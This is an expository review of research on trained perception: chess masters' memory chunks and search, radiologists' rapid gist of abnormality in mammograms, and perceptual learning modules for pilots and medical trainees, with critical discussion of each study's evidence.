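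Mirrored boards are a subtler test, because they change where the pieces stand but keep every attack and defence between them. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, flipped game positions from left to right, from top to bottom with the colours exchanged, or both ways. The flips rarely changed a position's value to either side. Twenty-five players saw each board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. Masters put back 77% of the pieces when left and right were unchanged and 63% when they were reversed. For Experts the figures were 50% and 39%, and for Class A players 35% and 28%.

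The drop suggests that many chunks are tied to particular squares, since a flip would make no difference to a chunk that recorded only that certain pawns protect the king. In a database of 10,500 games, 82% of white kings were on White's right-hand side of the board after 20 moves. A left-right flip moves them to the side where they are less common, so their surroundings match fewer of the patterns players have stored. A version of CHREST whose chunks all recorded exact squares lost 11.4 points when left and right were reversed, close to the players' average loss of 10.3.

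Pertti Saariluoma's experiments also suggest that players store patterns on exact squares. In one experiment he cut a single position into quarters and moved them to different parts of the board. When all four quarters had moved, players recalled the board about as badly as a random position. In a later experiment he built boards from quarters of four different games and kept each quarter in its usual place. Players recalled these boards almost as well as real positions. Players also have a good reason to store exact squares. A knight on c3 controls eight squares, but if the knight and the pawns around it all move two columns to the left, the knight controls only four.

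Even so, masters recalled 63% of the pieces on the mirrored boards, far more than on random ones. Some familiar patterns remain after a flip, and masters may also have general ideas that work anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon accept that masters must have such ideas, since the concept of a fork, one piece attacking two others at once, applies on any square.

### How many chunks does a master know?

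Chess masters are usually said to need about 50,000 chunks. The figure comes from a 1973 computer simulation by Simon and Kevin Gilmartin, who extrapolated from their results to a range of 10,000 to 100,000. People often compare 50,000 chunks to the vocabulary of a college-educated person, which makes it seem a plausible amount to learn.

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the number far too high. He argued that as few as 2,500 chunks might be enough if one chunk could represent the same pattern in either colour and on different parts of the board. The drop on mirrored boards counts against the idea that chunks ignore location. It is weaker evidence about colour, because flipping the board from top to bottom and exchanging the colours made no reliable difference. But Holding could not have used colour to halve the estimate, since Simon and Gilmartin's program already stored the white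 and black versions of a pattern as one chunk.

Rejecting Holding's figure does not confirm the figure of 50,000, because nobody has counted the chunks in a person's memory. Every estimate depends on the program that produces it. CHREST still fell short of the Masters with a simulated net of 300,000 chunks, while a related program that Gobet designed to model players' search used 150,000 to approximate a grandmaster. Gobet and Simon say they have no strong independent evidence of how many chunks human Masters have. The evidence supports only that the number is large, and probably in the tens of thousands or more if human chunks resemble those in the programs.

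### Recall in beginners and club players

People who are not masters also have chunks. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared chess players with non-players, identifying each person's chunks by having them recall positions repeatedly. When the positions came from games, the two groups' chunks differed in virtually every property. Among players with ratings, the largest chunk was bigger for stronger players.

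*The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of early chess learning by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues. In the study, 51 university students with between six and 24 months of basic training saw 20 positions from strong players' games and 20 random ones, each for five seconds, and then rebuilt them. They put back more pieces from the real positions. Recall of real positions was the best predictor of playing strength, explaining 35% of the differences in strength between the students. Tests of planning and mental flexibility did not predict strength. Scores on a visual working memory test were related to strength, but did not reliably improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for recall of real positions.

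*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.24 between general cognitive abilities and chess skill, so those abilities account for only about 6% of the variation in skill between players. The correlation with reasoning ability was somewhat higher among young players and unranked players.

The students' results show that memory for real positions is linked to chess skill after a year or two of play, but not that beginners choose moves by recognition. The students had no official ratings, so the researchers estimated their skill from ten chess puzzles, and spotting familiar patterns may help in solving such puzzles. The planning tests used general puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which people move discs between pegs, and did not measure how well students could work out chess moves. And playing a lot of chess could improve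 both memory for positions and skill without one causing the other.

### Recognition against search

Strong players recognise positions, but they also search, which means imagining a move, the opponent's reply, their own next move and so on, then judging the position they reach. Researchers disagree about how much of the difference between strong and weak players comes from each ability.

Much of the evidence comes from games with little time to think, on the assumption that time pressure limits search but barely affects recognition. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon looked at games that the world champion Garry Kasparov played against teams of four to eight strong players at once. He had much less time per move than in a tournament game, but his results were only slightly worse, by about 100 rating points. Bruce Burns, in *The Effects of Speed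 on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), reasoned that if recognition accounts for much of chess skill, results in five-minute blitz games should correlate highly with overall skill. They do, as Chang and Lane (2018) note in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*.

Whether Kasparov's loss was slight is a matter of judgement. A player can expect to score about 64% against an opponent rated 100 points lower, and losing 100 points would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth. The estimate is also rough. His median performance in these matches was 2682, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points.

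A different weakness of the blitz correlation is that strong players may search faster as well as recognise more, in which case they would win at any speed. Chang and Lane (2016) analysed speed games and found that players often spent considerable time on a few moves, the stronger players more often than the weaker ones, so blitz leaves some room for search. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, tested whether strong players depend more heavily on fast processes than weak ones do. If so, a shorter time limit should hurt weaker players more. They found that differences in rating predicted results less well as time limits became shorter, which suggests that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players. This is compatible with Burns's finding, because the ranking of players can stay much the same in blitz while the gaps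 between them narrow.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to find blunders in games between top grandmasters, usually defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. With about three minutes per move, the grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves. In rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move, they made 6.85. In blindfold games at about the same speed, where they could not see the pieces, they made 7.63, which was not reliably more than in the rapid games. Chabris and Hearst called the increase from slow to rapid games substantial and concluded that search mattered more than Chase and Simon had allowed.

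Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had less than a sixth of the time but blundered only 36.5% more often. He argued that the blunder rate should have risen much more if strength depended mainly on how many moves a player could search. He also pointed out that the program caught only gross mistakes, although top players often lose by accumulating small ones.

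Neither side can settle the matter with these data, because nobody predicted in advance how many extra blunders either theory allows. If each player makes 40 moves in a game, a player blunders about once in five slow games and about once in three and a half rapid games. The blindfold games are more interesting for the question of representation, because they suggest that the masters' grasp of a position barely depends on seeing it. Gobet cautions that blindfold players may choose safer moves, which would hide some of the difficulty.

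Direct measurements show that search does differ with skill. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reviews these studies and gives a reason de Groot saw so little difference. He mostly compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are about 600 points above the average player. Later studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger players searched more, although some grandmasters searched much less than masters. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) suspected that the positions had been too easy, so they used very complex ones. Stronger players then searched far deeper and considered more moves, sometimes ten times as many as in earlier studies. They concluded that experts adapt, relying mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short.

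An experiment by Holding and Reynolds (1982) separated memory from search even more sharply. They briefly showed random positions to players from novices to Experts. Stronger players recalled the positions no better than weaker ones but were better at searching for the best move, so the initial glance could not explain their advantage. Gobet and Simon (1998) reply in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* that players can also recognise familiar patterns in the positions they imagine, and that these patterns suggest the next move. Chase and Simon had already described this process in 1973. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a memory test on the starting position can't measure what a player recognises three moves later.

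Gobet later turned the idea into a model called SEARCH, in which chunks and templates suggest moves at each step. In a version with 150,000 chunks, templates produced 62% of the moves it considered, smaller chunks 23%, and general rules of thumb the remaining 15%. These percentages describe the model, not measurements of grandmasters, but they show how a player could search with few wasted moves. This matters because people cannot examine vastly more positions to make up for missing knowledge, as chess programs can.

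Saariluoma found a sign that patterns guide search in people too. When a chess problem had both a short, unusual route to checkmate and a longer, familiar one, players tended to choose the familiar route. This preference resembles the automatic operation that Fodor listed as a mark of a mental module, but a player who has found a sure win has little reason to look for a shorter one.

If recognition guides each step of a search, chess strength cannot be neatly divided between recognition and search. Better recognition makes search more efficient, since a master who knows at once that an imagined position is winning can stop there, while a weaker player has to calculate further. The time-pressure studies therefore measure how much strength remains when players have less time to combine the two. A great deal remains, including a grandmaster's strong grasp of positions never seen before. But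 the losses under time pressure and the deeper search in hard positions show that trained recognition is only part of what makes a master.

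## What do radiologists see in half a second?

A chess master can rebuild most of a board after seeing it for one second. Radiologists can often report less after a glance at a scan. Some report a feeling that the image is abnormal, although they can't yet point to anything wrong with it. This feeling comes from what researchers call the gist of the image, an overall impression that forms within about half a second, before any search.

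People grasp the general meaning, or gist, of a photograph of an everyday scene within about a tenth of a second. They may be sure that it contained an animal without knowing which animal or where it was. If practice gives radiologists a similar ability with X-rays, that would support calling their skill a new native representation.

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine ran the best-known early test in 1975, showing radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds. The radiologists reached a d′ of about 1, compared with about 2.5 when they could view the images freely.

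In 2013 Karla Evans and colleagues did a similar experiment with mammograms, choosing subtle abnormalities that radiologists often miss even when they can take their time. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) reports that the radiologists' d′ was about 0.7 after 250 milliseconds and up to about 1 after two seconds. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) gives slightly higher figures for this line of work, about 1 at 250 milliseconds and 1.14 at 500. Radiologists who could view the mammograms freely reached 1.9.

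### A first impression that guides the eyes

Kundel and Nodine explained such results with a model that they and their colleagues revised several times. In the later version, which they called the holistic model, an expert reads an image roughly as follows:

1. Within about a second, the radiologist takes in the whole image and compares it with a stored idea of what a normal image looks like.
2. Attention and then the eyes go to the places where the image departs from the normal pattern.
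3. The radiologist inspects those places closely and also scans the rest of the image for less conspicuous abnormalities.

The main evidence comes from eye tracking. Kundel and colleagues found that radiologists looked at about two-thirds of the cancers in a set of mammograms within the first second. Inexperienced readers have to examine most of an image before they find the lesion.

But quick eye movements don't prove that radiologists process the whole image first. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review, explains that people can shift attention faster than they can move their eyes, so a radiologist may have checked several places before the first eye movement, which then only confirms what attention has already found. Simple features can also steer attention. Lung nodules are small, white and round, so a person looking for them will attend to spots like that. An experiment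 by Litchfield and Donovan also counts against the model, because a brief preview of the image did not help radiologists search it afterwards. But they had to search through a small window that moved with their gaze, and Bilalić and colleagues suspect that this stopped them from building on their first impression.

Evans's group went further and proposed that radiologists may not learn from the glimpse where an abnormality is. In the 2013 experiment, the radiologists saw a blank outline of the breasts after each image and clicked where they thought the abnormality had been. They could tell abnormal images from normal ones, but their clicks were no better than chance. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, illustrate the two views with everyday examples. After a glimpse of a kitchen, a person knows roughly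 where to look for the toaster, and in Kundel and Nodine's model radiologists gain similar knowledge from an image. After a glimpse of a shelf of textbooks, a person knows that it is unlikely to hold a romance novel, but not where to look for one.

Other experiments did find location information. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich reported that breast-screening radiologists could detect and locate a mass after 250 milliseconds. When Carrigan and colleagues later showed chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds, nodules that were irrelevant to the task still drew radiologists' attention to their location, but did not draw untrained people's. These studies used different images from Evans's, which included architectural distortions, where the breast tissue is pulled out of shape without a clear lump. These are much harder to locate than a single mass. Radiologists probably get a rough location when the lesion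 is distinct and only a general suspicion when it is not.

Part of that general suspicion seems to come from fine texture. Radiologists' d′ was 1.06 for full mammograms. It fell to 0.26 when Evans and colleagues blurred the images so that only the coarse structure remained, but only to 0.96 when they removed the coarse structure and kept the fine detail. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* supports this, since measures of texture across a whole mammogram predicted how abnormal it would look to radiologists at a glance.

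### Mammograms from before any visible cancer

The most striking evidence for a signal spread over the whole image comes from mammograms with no lesion to find. Brennan and colleagues showed 200 mammograms to 23 breast radiologists and breast physicians, most of whom read more than 2,000 cases a year. Each image appeared for half a second, then a blank white shape of the breast replaced it to stop further visual processing. The readers rated each image from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal), without feedback.

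There were 40 images in each of five categories:

- mammograms with a visible cancer, which a biopsy had confirmed;
- earlier mammograms that readers had passed as normal, although signs of the cancer were visible in hindsight;
- mammograms of the healthy breast of women with cancer in the other one;
- earlier mammograms with no visible sign of cancer, from women who received a diagnosis two years later;
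- normal mammograms from women who were still free of cancer two years later.

Brennan and colleagues compared each of the other categories with the normal images. Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen image from the category than to a randomly chosen normal image. A reader who guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect reader has 1. If the ratings for both kinds of image follow bell curves of equal width, AUC converts to d′ by

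d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

The table gives the results, with d′ calculated in this way.

| Category, compared with normal images | Median AUC | Range across the 23 readers | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cancer | 0.81 | 0.65 to 0.92 | 1.26 |
| Earlier image, cancer visible in hindsight | about 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Healthy breast, cancer in the other | about 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.73 | 0.5 |
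| Earlier image, no visible sign | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.2 |

Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on the images with no visible sign, so the effect did not come from just a few gifted readers. But it was very small. A reader with a d′ of 0.2 who called half the images abnormal would flag 54% of the women who later had cancer and 46% of those who did not.

Brennan and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The readers saw only one breast at a time, so they could not have compared left with right. Breast density, a risk factor for cancer, did not differ reliably between the normal images and the others. The result also remained significant without the two highest-rated images, so it was not due to a few odd-looking images.

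The readers might also have glimpsed a lesion by luck, in which case they should have given higher ratings to images with large lesions or with lesions near the centre of the screen, where they were looking. Neither lesion size nor distance from the centre made a reliable difference. But Brennan and colleagues ran this analysis only on the ratings of the two best readers, with 40 images per category, so it could have missed a modest effect. The images without any visible sign are better evidence against lucky glimpses, provided that the experts who sorted them didn't miss any signs.

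The signal may reflect a raised risk of cancer rather than an early trace of a tumour. Women who have had cancer in one breast are at higher risk in the other, and their breast tissue may look slightly different whether or not a cancer is growing in it. Brennan and colleagues therefore describe the signal as a sign of raised risk "now or in the future".

### Untrained eyes and extra time

Raat and colleagues asked whether people without training could do the same if they had longer to look. They gave 23 psychology undergraduates a short presentation on how mammograms work and what common abnormalities look like. The students then rated 80 mammograms in two sessions on different days, seeing each image for half a second in one session and until they pressed a key in the other. Overall, their d′ was not reliably above 0 in either session, and statistical tests favoured, by about three to one,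 the conclusion that they were guessing.

The students weren't responding at random, however. They rated the mammograms of women who later developed cancer as more normal than the normal ones. Raat and colleagues found that these images were less dense than the others and concluded that the students had probably judged by density or complexity. The radiologists rated the same images as more abnormal than the normal ones, so they must have responded to something else.

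This control shows that the first impression depends on training. It does not test whether an untrained person could find a tumour by searching carefully, because participants in the untimed session were instructed to go by their first impression and not to search. The students took about four seconds per image.

The radiologists in the untimed condition had the same instructions and took about five and a half seconds, compared with about two minutes for an examination in clinical screening. Their d′ was somewhat higher than that of radiologists who had half a second, but their AUC was not reliably higher, and Raat and colleagues concluded that the extra time had brought no clear benefit. A small benefit would be hard to detect, though, because the two conditions had different radiologists, 16 tested at a conference in 2018 and 11 at the same conference a year later.

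### Teaching the first impression to novices

Radiologists see thousands of images a year, but they also study anatomy and disease. To find out whether exposure and feedback are enough without that study, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, trained 15 adults with no medical background. Over nine sessions the participants rated about 6,500 mammograms. After each one they learned only whether the image was normal or abnormal and whether they had been right. Nobody told them what to look for or where. Before training, after the last session, and seven to ten days later, they took a test that showed each image for half a second.

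The average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38, which for an unbiased viewer means about two more correct answers per hundred, but this gain was not statistically significant. AUC rose only from 0.582 to 0.589. Participants also became more willing to call any image abnormal.

Raat and colleagues then split the group into nine people whose d′ had tended to improve over the nine sessions and six whose d′ had not. The nine learners' average d′ on the test rose by 0.21 to 0.43. On images with no visible lesion they reached 0.57, close to the 0.59 that radiologists achieved in another experiment with healthy breasts of women who had cancer in the other breast. The two experiments used different images, so this may be a coincidence. The learners had also been above chance on images with no visible lesion before the training began. Raat and colleagues simulated people who rate images at random and showed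 that splitting them in the same way would not create a gain on the test. But a subgroup of nine, chosen after the whole group had shown no reliable gain, is still weak evidence.

A week or so later the learners had lost most of their improvement. Raat and colleagues take this as a sign that the training had tuned their vision rather than taught them a rule, since a person who has learned a rule tends to keep it. They point out that radiologists' ability to read gist is also related to the number of cases they read per year, not to their years of experience. But perceptual learning is by definition lasting, and a gain that mostly disappears within ten days hardly qualifies. At most, the experiment captured an early stage of learning that needs far more practice to become permanent.

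Novices do better when the abnormality is something they can see. In experiments by Jay Hegdé, people without medical training learned to recognise obvious breast abnormalities after about 600 mammograms and reached a d′ of about 2.5, though with unlimited viewing time. Pigeons have learned to recognise the tiny calcium deposits that can signal breast cancer, but they failed to learn to tell benign masses from suspicious ones.

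DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, obtained a much stronger first impression with much less training. Twenty undergraduates worked through a perceptual learning module (PLM), a program of many short trials in which they classified microscope slides of skin tissue as normal or as showing one of four kinds of disease or damage. After each trial, the program gave the correct answer and, unlike the mammogram training, highlighted the diseased area. It stopped showing a category once the student had classified three of its slides in a row correctly and quickly enough. On average, the training took 45 minutes and included 258 presentations of abnormal slides and 57 of normal ones.

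Afterwards the students saw slides for half a second each and judged whether they were normal. They reached a d′ of 1.06, about the same as radiologists reach when they glimpse a mammogram. They did almost as well on slides they had never seen (1.03) as on familiar ones (1.10), so they had not simply memorised the slides. When they correctly called a slide abnormal, they named the right kind of abnormality 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

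DiGirolamo and colleagues did not test the students before the training and had no untrained comparison group, so the training may not account for all of the d′ of 1.06. Diseased skin may be easier to tell from healthy skin at a glance than a cancerous breast is from a normal one.

After each answer, the students reported whether they had known it or guessed. Their d′ was 1.44 when they said they knew and still 0.68 when they said they guessed, which was 45% of the time. This resembles the radiologists' feeling that something is wrong, though students who were only fairly sure may also have chosen "guess", because there was no option in between.

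The "know" answers also provide some support for the first step of Kundel and Nodine's model, in which the viewer compares the image with a stored idea of a normal one. Students who had needed fewer normal slides to master the normal category were better at detecting abnormality. The number of normal slides they had needed explained 44% of the differences between students, and the number of abnormal slides explained none. DiGirolamo and colleagues conclude that the students had formed a template of normal tissue, by which they mean a mental standard for comparison, not the chess player's template with open slots. They recommend that trainee radiologists and pathologists learn what is normal first.

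The correlation comes from only 20 students, so it is suggestive at best. Students who mastered the normal slides quickly may have been more observant to begin with, although that advantage should also have shown up with the abnormal slides. To test the recommendation, researchers would have to assign some trainees to study normal images first and others to study a mixture, and compare the two groups.

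### Whole images and single nodules

Radiologists are less accurate when an X-ray is upside down, much as everyone is with faces. Bilalić and colleagues also tested them at 500 milliseconds, long enough for another glance or two. The extra time raised their d′ to about 1.5 on upright X-rays but did not help on upside-down ones. This fits a model in which each glance builds on the one before, as in CHREST's simulated glances at a chessboard.

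In a second experiment, a red star marked a spot for one second before the X-ray appeared, and participants said whether the tissue there contained a nodule. Inversion no longer made any difference. Medical students now did better than chance, which they had not done when judging the whole X-ray, and the radiologists' lead shrank from a d′ of about 1 to about 0.6. Much of the radiologists' advantage seems to lie in taking in the whole image quickly, and less in recognising a nodule once they know where to look. But nodules are simple, uniform shapes, and Bilalić and colleagues accept that a more complex abnormality such as pneumonia might produce a different result.

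Radiologists process mammograms less holistically than faces. In 2018, Chin and colleagues showed radiologists both kinds of image for 250 milliseconds. Turning the images upside down reduced the radiologists' d′ by about 1 for recognising emotions in faces and by about 0.3 for detecting abnormalities in mammograms, though the mammogram task was harder, which left less room for a drop. Radiology residents with little experience showed the effect for faces but not for mammograms, so sensitivity to a mammogram's orientation develops with practice. Holistic processing therefore explains some of what experienced radiologists do at a glance, but it can't explain why they remain above chance on inverted mammograms.

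### How far to trust the first impression

Radiologists' impressions from a half-second glimpse are less useful than the definite answer Simon's cook got from her intuition, because they are inaccurate and inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists each rated the same half-second mammograms on two occasions. The study measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when the ratings match perfectly. Only 13 radiologists reached 0.6, the usual minimum for a reliable measure, and none reached 0.75, the usual mark of good reliability. Agreement between different radiologists was much lower, at 0.31. The more accurate radiologists were also more consistent, which would not happen if the ratings were only noise.

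A weak signal can still be useful if it adds something to a full reading. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2021), in *Global processing provides malignancy evidence*, had 19 radiologists assess the same 60 cases twice, once from a half-second flash and once in the usual way. They argue that the two assessments complement each other. Normally, a detailed reading that finds nothing overrules the initial suspicion. Brennan and colleagues suggest recording the first impression before the detailed reading, and sending the case to another radiologist if the impression was abnormal but the reading was normal. They say researchers would have to establish whether this is worth the cost.

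### What experts miss

Trained perception also depends on what the expert is looking for. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to scroll through the slices of lung CT scans and look for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last of five scans. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

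Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible because one's attention is on something else. Radiologists have not practised finding gorillas, so missing one does not show that they perceive lungs poorly. But the unexpected findings in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that covers five such studies in radiology, include some that matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass. If radiologists picked up every abnormality automatically, what they noticed would not depend on their current task. Radiologists who have noticed one abnormality are also less likely to notice another.

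Radiologists also miss cancers in routine screening. Brennan and colleagues cite estimates that 5% to 30% of cancers go undetected on screening mammograms, and up to half for some kinds of lesion and breast. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review from January 2026, describes one common cause. A screening examination includes two views of each breast, and between 9% and 38% of cancers show up in only one of them. Radiologists then often mistake the lesion for normal tissue or dismiss it as a harmless asymmetry. In these cases they may see the lesion but misjudge it, and a better first impression might not prevent that. In one example from the review, a 41-year-old woman's mammograms showed a faint distortion in one view. One reader did not report it, but a second did, and a biopsy found an invasive cancer.

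## Can pilots' trained perception be taught in hours?

Radiologists develop their first impression from whatever cases come to them, and pilots learn to see in a similarly unplanned way over hundreds of hours in the air. Kellman and Kaiser (1994), in *Perceptual Learning Modules in Flight Training*, tried to teach the useful part of that experience in a few hours at a screen. The method has since spread to medical schools.

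A pilot inside a cloud cannot see the horizon and has to tell from the instruments, commonly six main ones in a small aircraft, whether the aircraft is climbing, descending or turning. Experienced pilots seem to grasp the situation from brief glances at the panel, while novices search the instruments slowly, one by one. Kellman and Kaiser offered this as a casual observation, not a measurement.

Pilots who fly by sight have to match the ground below to a chart, and experience does not teach this reliably. Every year some pilots get lost, and a few airline crews land at the wrong airport. When Kellman and Kaiser searched a database of aviation safety reports, they easily found 100 in which mistakes in visual navigation had seriously compromised safety.

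### Many short trials instead of a lecture

Kellman (2013), in *Adaptive and Perceptual Learning Technologies in Medical Education and Training*, presents PLMs, the kind of program that taught undergraduates to recognise diseased skin, as part of the first systematic, computer-based way to teach pattern recognition. Kellman and Massey give it three main properties:

- The learner's task is to recognise, compare or classify patterns. It need not involve working out a numerical answer.
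- There are many short trials with varied examples, usually with feedback. If every climbing turn looked the same, a learner could memorise one picture. When the examples vary, the learner has to find what they have in common.
- Explanation plays only a small part. A short introduction is acceptable, but the learning comes from the trials.

The varied examples set PLMs apart from most laboratory studies of perceptual learning, which repeat a few fixed images over many trials.

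The evidence for leaving out explicit instruction is mixed. *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, a 2026 scoping review, describes experiments in which novices learned to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from benign and malignant examples shown side by side. Teaching novices diagnostic rules did little to improve their accuracy. In chick sexing, however, one page of instructions brought novices nearly to expert accuracy.

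### The flight experiments

For the navigation module, Kellman and Kaiser filmed the ground from a small aircraft flying 2,000 feet above central and coastal California. On each trial, a participant watched a 20-second clip, chose the aircraft's position from three places on a chart, and received feedback.

The experiment had four groups of four people. One group were pilots with 500 to 2,500 hours of flying, and the other three had never flown. Everyone learned the basic chart symbols. One novice group also heard advice like that given to trainee pilots, for example that lakes and interstate highways make good landmarks but small local roads can mislead. This group, a second novice group that heard no advice, and the pilots worked through 180 different clips in two 90-minute sessions. The third novice group, the controls, did only 20 trials at the start and 20 at the end.

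The advice made no reliable difference, so Kellman and Kaiser treated the two trained novice groups as one group of eight. The result fits the idea that explanation adds little, but with four people in each group, only a very large benefit would have shown up.

In the instrument module, four pilots and ten undergraduates who had never flown saw pictures of a six-instrument panel and classified each by pressing one of seven keys. The choices were straight and level flight, a straight climb, a straight descent, a level turn, a climbing turn, a descending turn, or a conflict between instruments, which means one has failed. Pilots rarely encounter such failures, so ordinary flying gives them little practice at recognizing them.

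The participants had less than five minutes of explanation and 30 trials to learn the keys. They then did 216 trials in about an hour. They received no feedback on individual answers, only their score and average time after every 24 trials.

| | Navigation | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in non-pilots' response time | 59% | 55% |
| Fall in pilots' response time | 61% | 58% |
| Accuracy of trained non-pilots, compared with pilots before training | higher (p < 0.01) | no reliable difference |
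| Speed of trained non-pilots, compared with pilots before training | marginally faster (p < 0.10) | faster (p < 0.001) |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two groups were in fact equally good.

According to the abstract, non-pilots were "as accurate and faster" than untrained pilots in both modules after one to two hours of training. This is true of the instrument module. In the navigation module, the trained non-pilots were more accurate than the untrained pilots, but their speed advantage could easily be due to chance. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. With a two-sided test, p for the speed advantage would be about 0.16.

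Training times are also shorter in later accounts. The navigation module took three hours, but Kellman and Massey's 2013 account gives less than an hour. The clips alone would take an hour to play in full.

A more serious problem is that the comparison is between novices who had just spent one to three hours with a program and pilots who were using it for the first time. The pilots improved by about the same proportion as the novices. They also stayed ahead on navigation accuracy and on speed with the instruments, and there was no reliable sign that the novices were catching up on either.

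Perhaps even experienced pilots can become much faster at reading a panel, but part of the gain may have come from getting used to the program, for example to the arrows that stood for moving needles. The instrument module had no control group to help separate these explanations. The control group in the navigation module did not become more accurate, but Kellman and Kaiser did not measure its speed, so there is no comparison for the 55% to 61% falls in response time.

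The experiments also do not show whether participants learned to read charts in general. Each navigation clip was new, but all of them came from the region on one chart, so participants may have learned only that chart. The response times cannot show whether trained novices took in the instrument panel at a glance, as radiologists can with an X-ray, because the panel stayed in view until they answered.

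### From the screen to the cockpit

Kellman and Kaiser acknowledged that they had not tested anyone in flight, and that a skill practised on its own might not fit into real flying, where the pilot has to do several things at once. They thought the automaticity gained from a module might help.

*Lessons learnt and lessons missed from flight simulation* (2023) describes how to test such a claim. One group of trainees learns only in the aircraft, another does part of its training on the ground, and researchers compare how well the two groups fly. In a good case, five hours in a simulator might replace two hours of flying. With a poor simulator or poor teaching, the same five hours might leave trainees needing ten extra hours of flying.

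Good performance in a simulator is not evidence that a skill transfers to a real aircraft, as *Objective Fidelity Evaluation in Multisensory Virtual Environments* (2012) points out. *Study on the effects of mental training on brain functional networks* (2026) concerns mental training and simulated landings on an aircraft carrier. The training includes practice in judging distance, orientation and speed, as well as exercises in attention, memory and multitasking, so any benefit would be hard to credit to the perceptual part alone.

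### Surgical videos and tissue slides

In keyhole surgery, surgeons see the organs through a camera, and trainees often have trouble recognising the anatomy. Guerlain, Green and colleagues (2004), in *Improving surgical pattern recognition through repetitive viewing of video clips*, tested a remedy with 30 medical students. One group watched several clips of the same step in a row, each from a different operation, before going on to the next. A control group watched videos of the same cases for the same length of time without this structure.

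Only the students who saw the ordered clips improved on questions about perception and procedure, and neither group improved on questions about facts or strategy. Both groups spent the same time on the same cases, so the order of the clips probably made the difference. Kellman and Massey credit perceptual learning, but the better scores on procedure suggest that these students also learned something besides perception. The test also consisted of questions, so it didn't measure how well the students could operate.

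Other modules adapt to each learner. Kellman and Krasne (2018), in *Accelerating expertise*, explain the method with a module on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It covers 15 diagnoses and typically has 30 to 40 patients' recordings for each. Training works as follows:

1. The learner sees an ECG and has 30 seconds to choose one of four diagnoses.
2. The program shows the correct answer, describes the key features of that diagnosis and marks them on the recording.
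3. The program decides when to show the same diagnosis again, with a different patient's ECG. It comes back soon after a wrong answer, later after a slow correct answer, and later still after a fast correct answer.
4. As in the skin-tissue training, the program stops showing a diagnosis after three correct answers in a row, here each within 15 seconds.

The second step brings some explanation back into the method, so learners may gain facts as well as perception.

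Third-year medical students raised their accuracy from 54% to 86% in an average of an hour and a half with the module. Emergency medicine residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, had scored 76% before using it. As in the flight study, trained novices outscored more experienced people who were untrained. The residents then reached 90% in 40 minutes.

A year later, 113 people who had used the module scored 67%, compared with 58% for 143 who had not. This nine-point lead is much smaller than the gain of about 30 points that students showed immediately after training. The benefit lasted better for answers that were both correct and given within 15 seconds, where the lead after a year was 17 points, about half of the original gain.

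Krasne had earlier worked on histopathology, the study of diseased tissue under the microscope. Students often learn a disease from one slide and then have trouble recognising it on another. Krasne, Hillman and colleagues (2013) set out to address this problem in *Applying perceptual and adaptive learning techniques for teaching introductory histopathology*. DiGirolamo and colleagues trained their undergraduates with a version of the module from that paper.

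Kellman and Massey report that first- and second-year medical students at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the histopathology module and another on skin lesions. Most students finished a module in 15 to 35 minutes. Afterward they classified new cases more accurately and in 53% less time, with average effect sizes between 1.0 and 1.5. An effect size of 1.0 is a gain of one standard deviation, which would lift an average student to about the 84th percentile of the original group. Insight Learning Technology, a company that sells such modules, says on its web page *Histopathology PALM Training* that most of the improvement in histopathology lasted six to seven weeks.

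### Heart scans and the size of the effect

The size of the measured effect depends on the comparison. In *The impact of a perceptual and adaptive learning module on transoesophageal echocardiography*, Romito, Krasne and colleagues (2016) used a module of about 29 minutes to teach 12 first-year anaesthesiology residents to recognise heart conditions in ultrasound videos. Twelve other residents received only the usual teaching. The researchers assigned residents to the groups by their existing rotations, not at random.

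| Correct diagnoses | Before | Immediately after | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the module | 38% | 79% | 67% |
| Usual teaching only | 43% | not tested | 53% |

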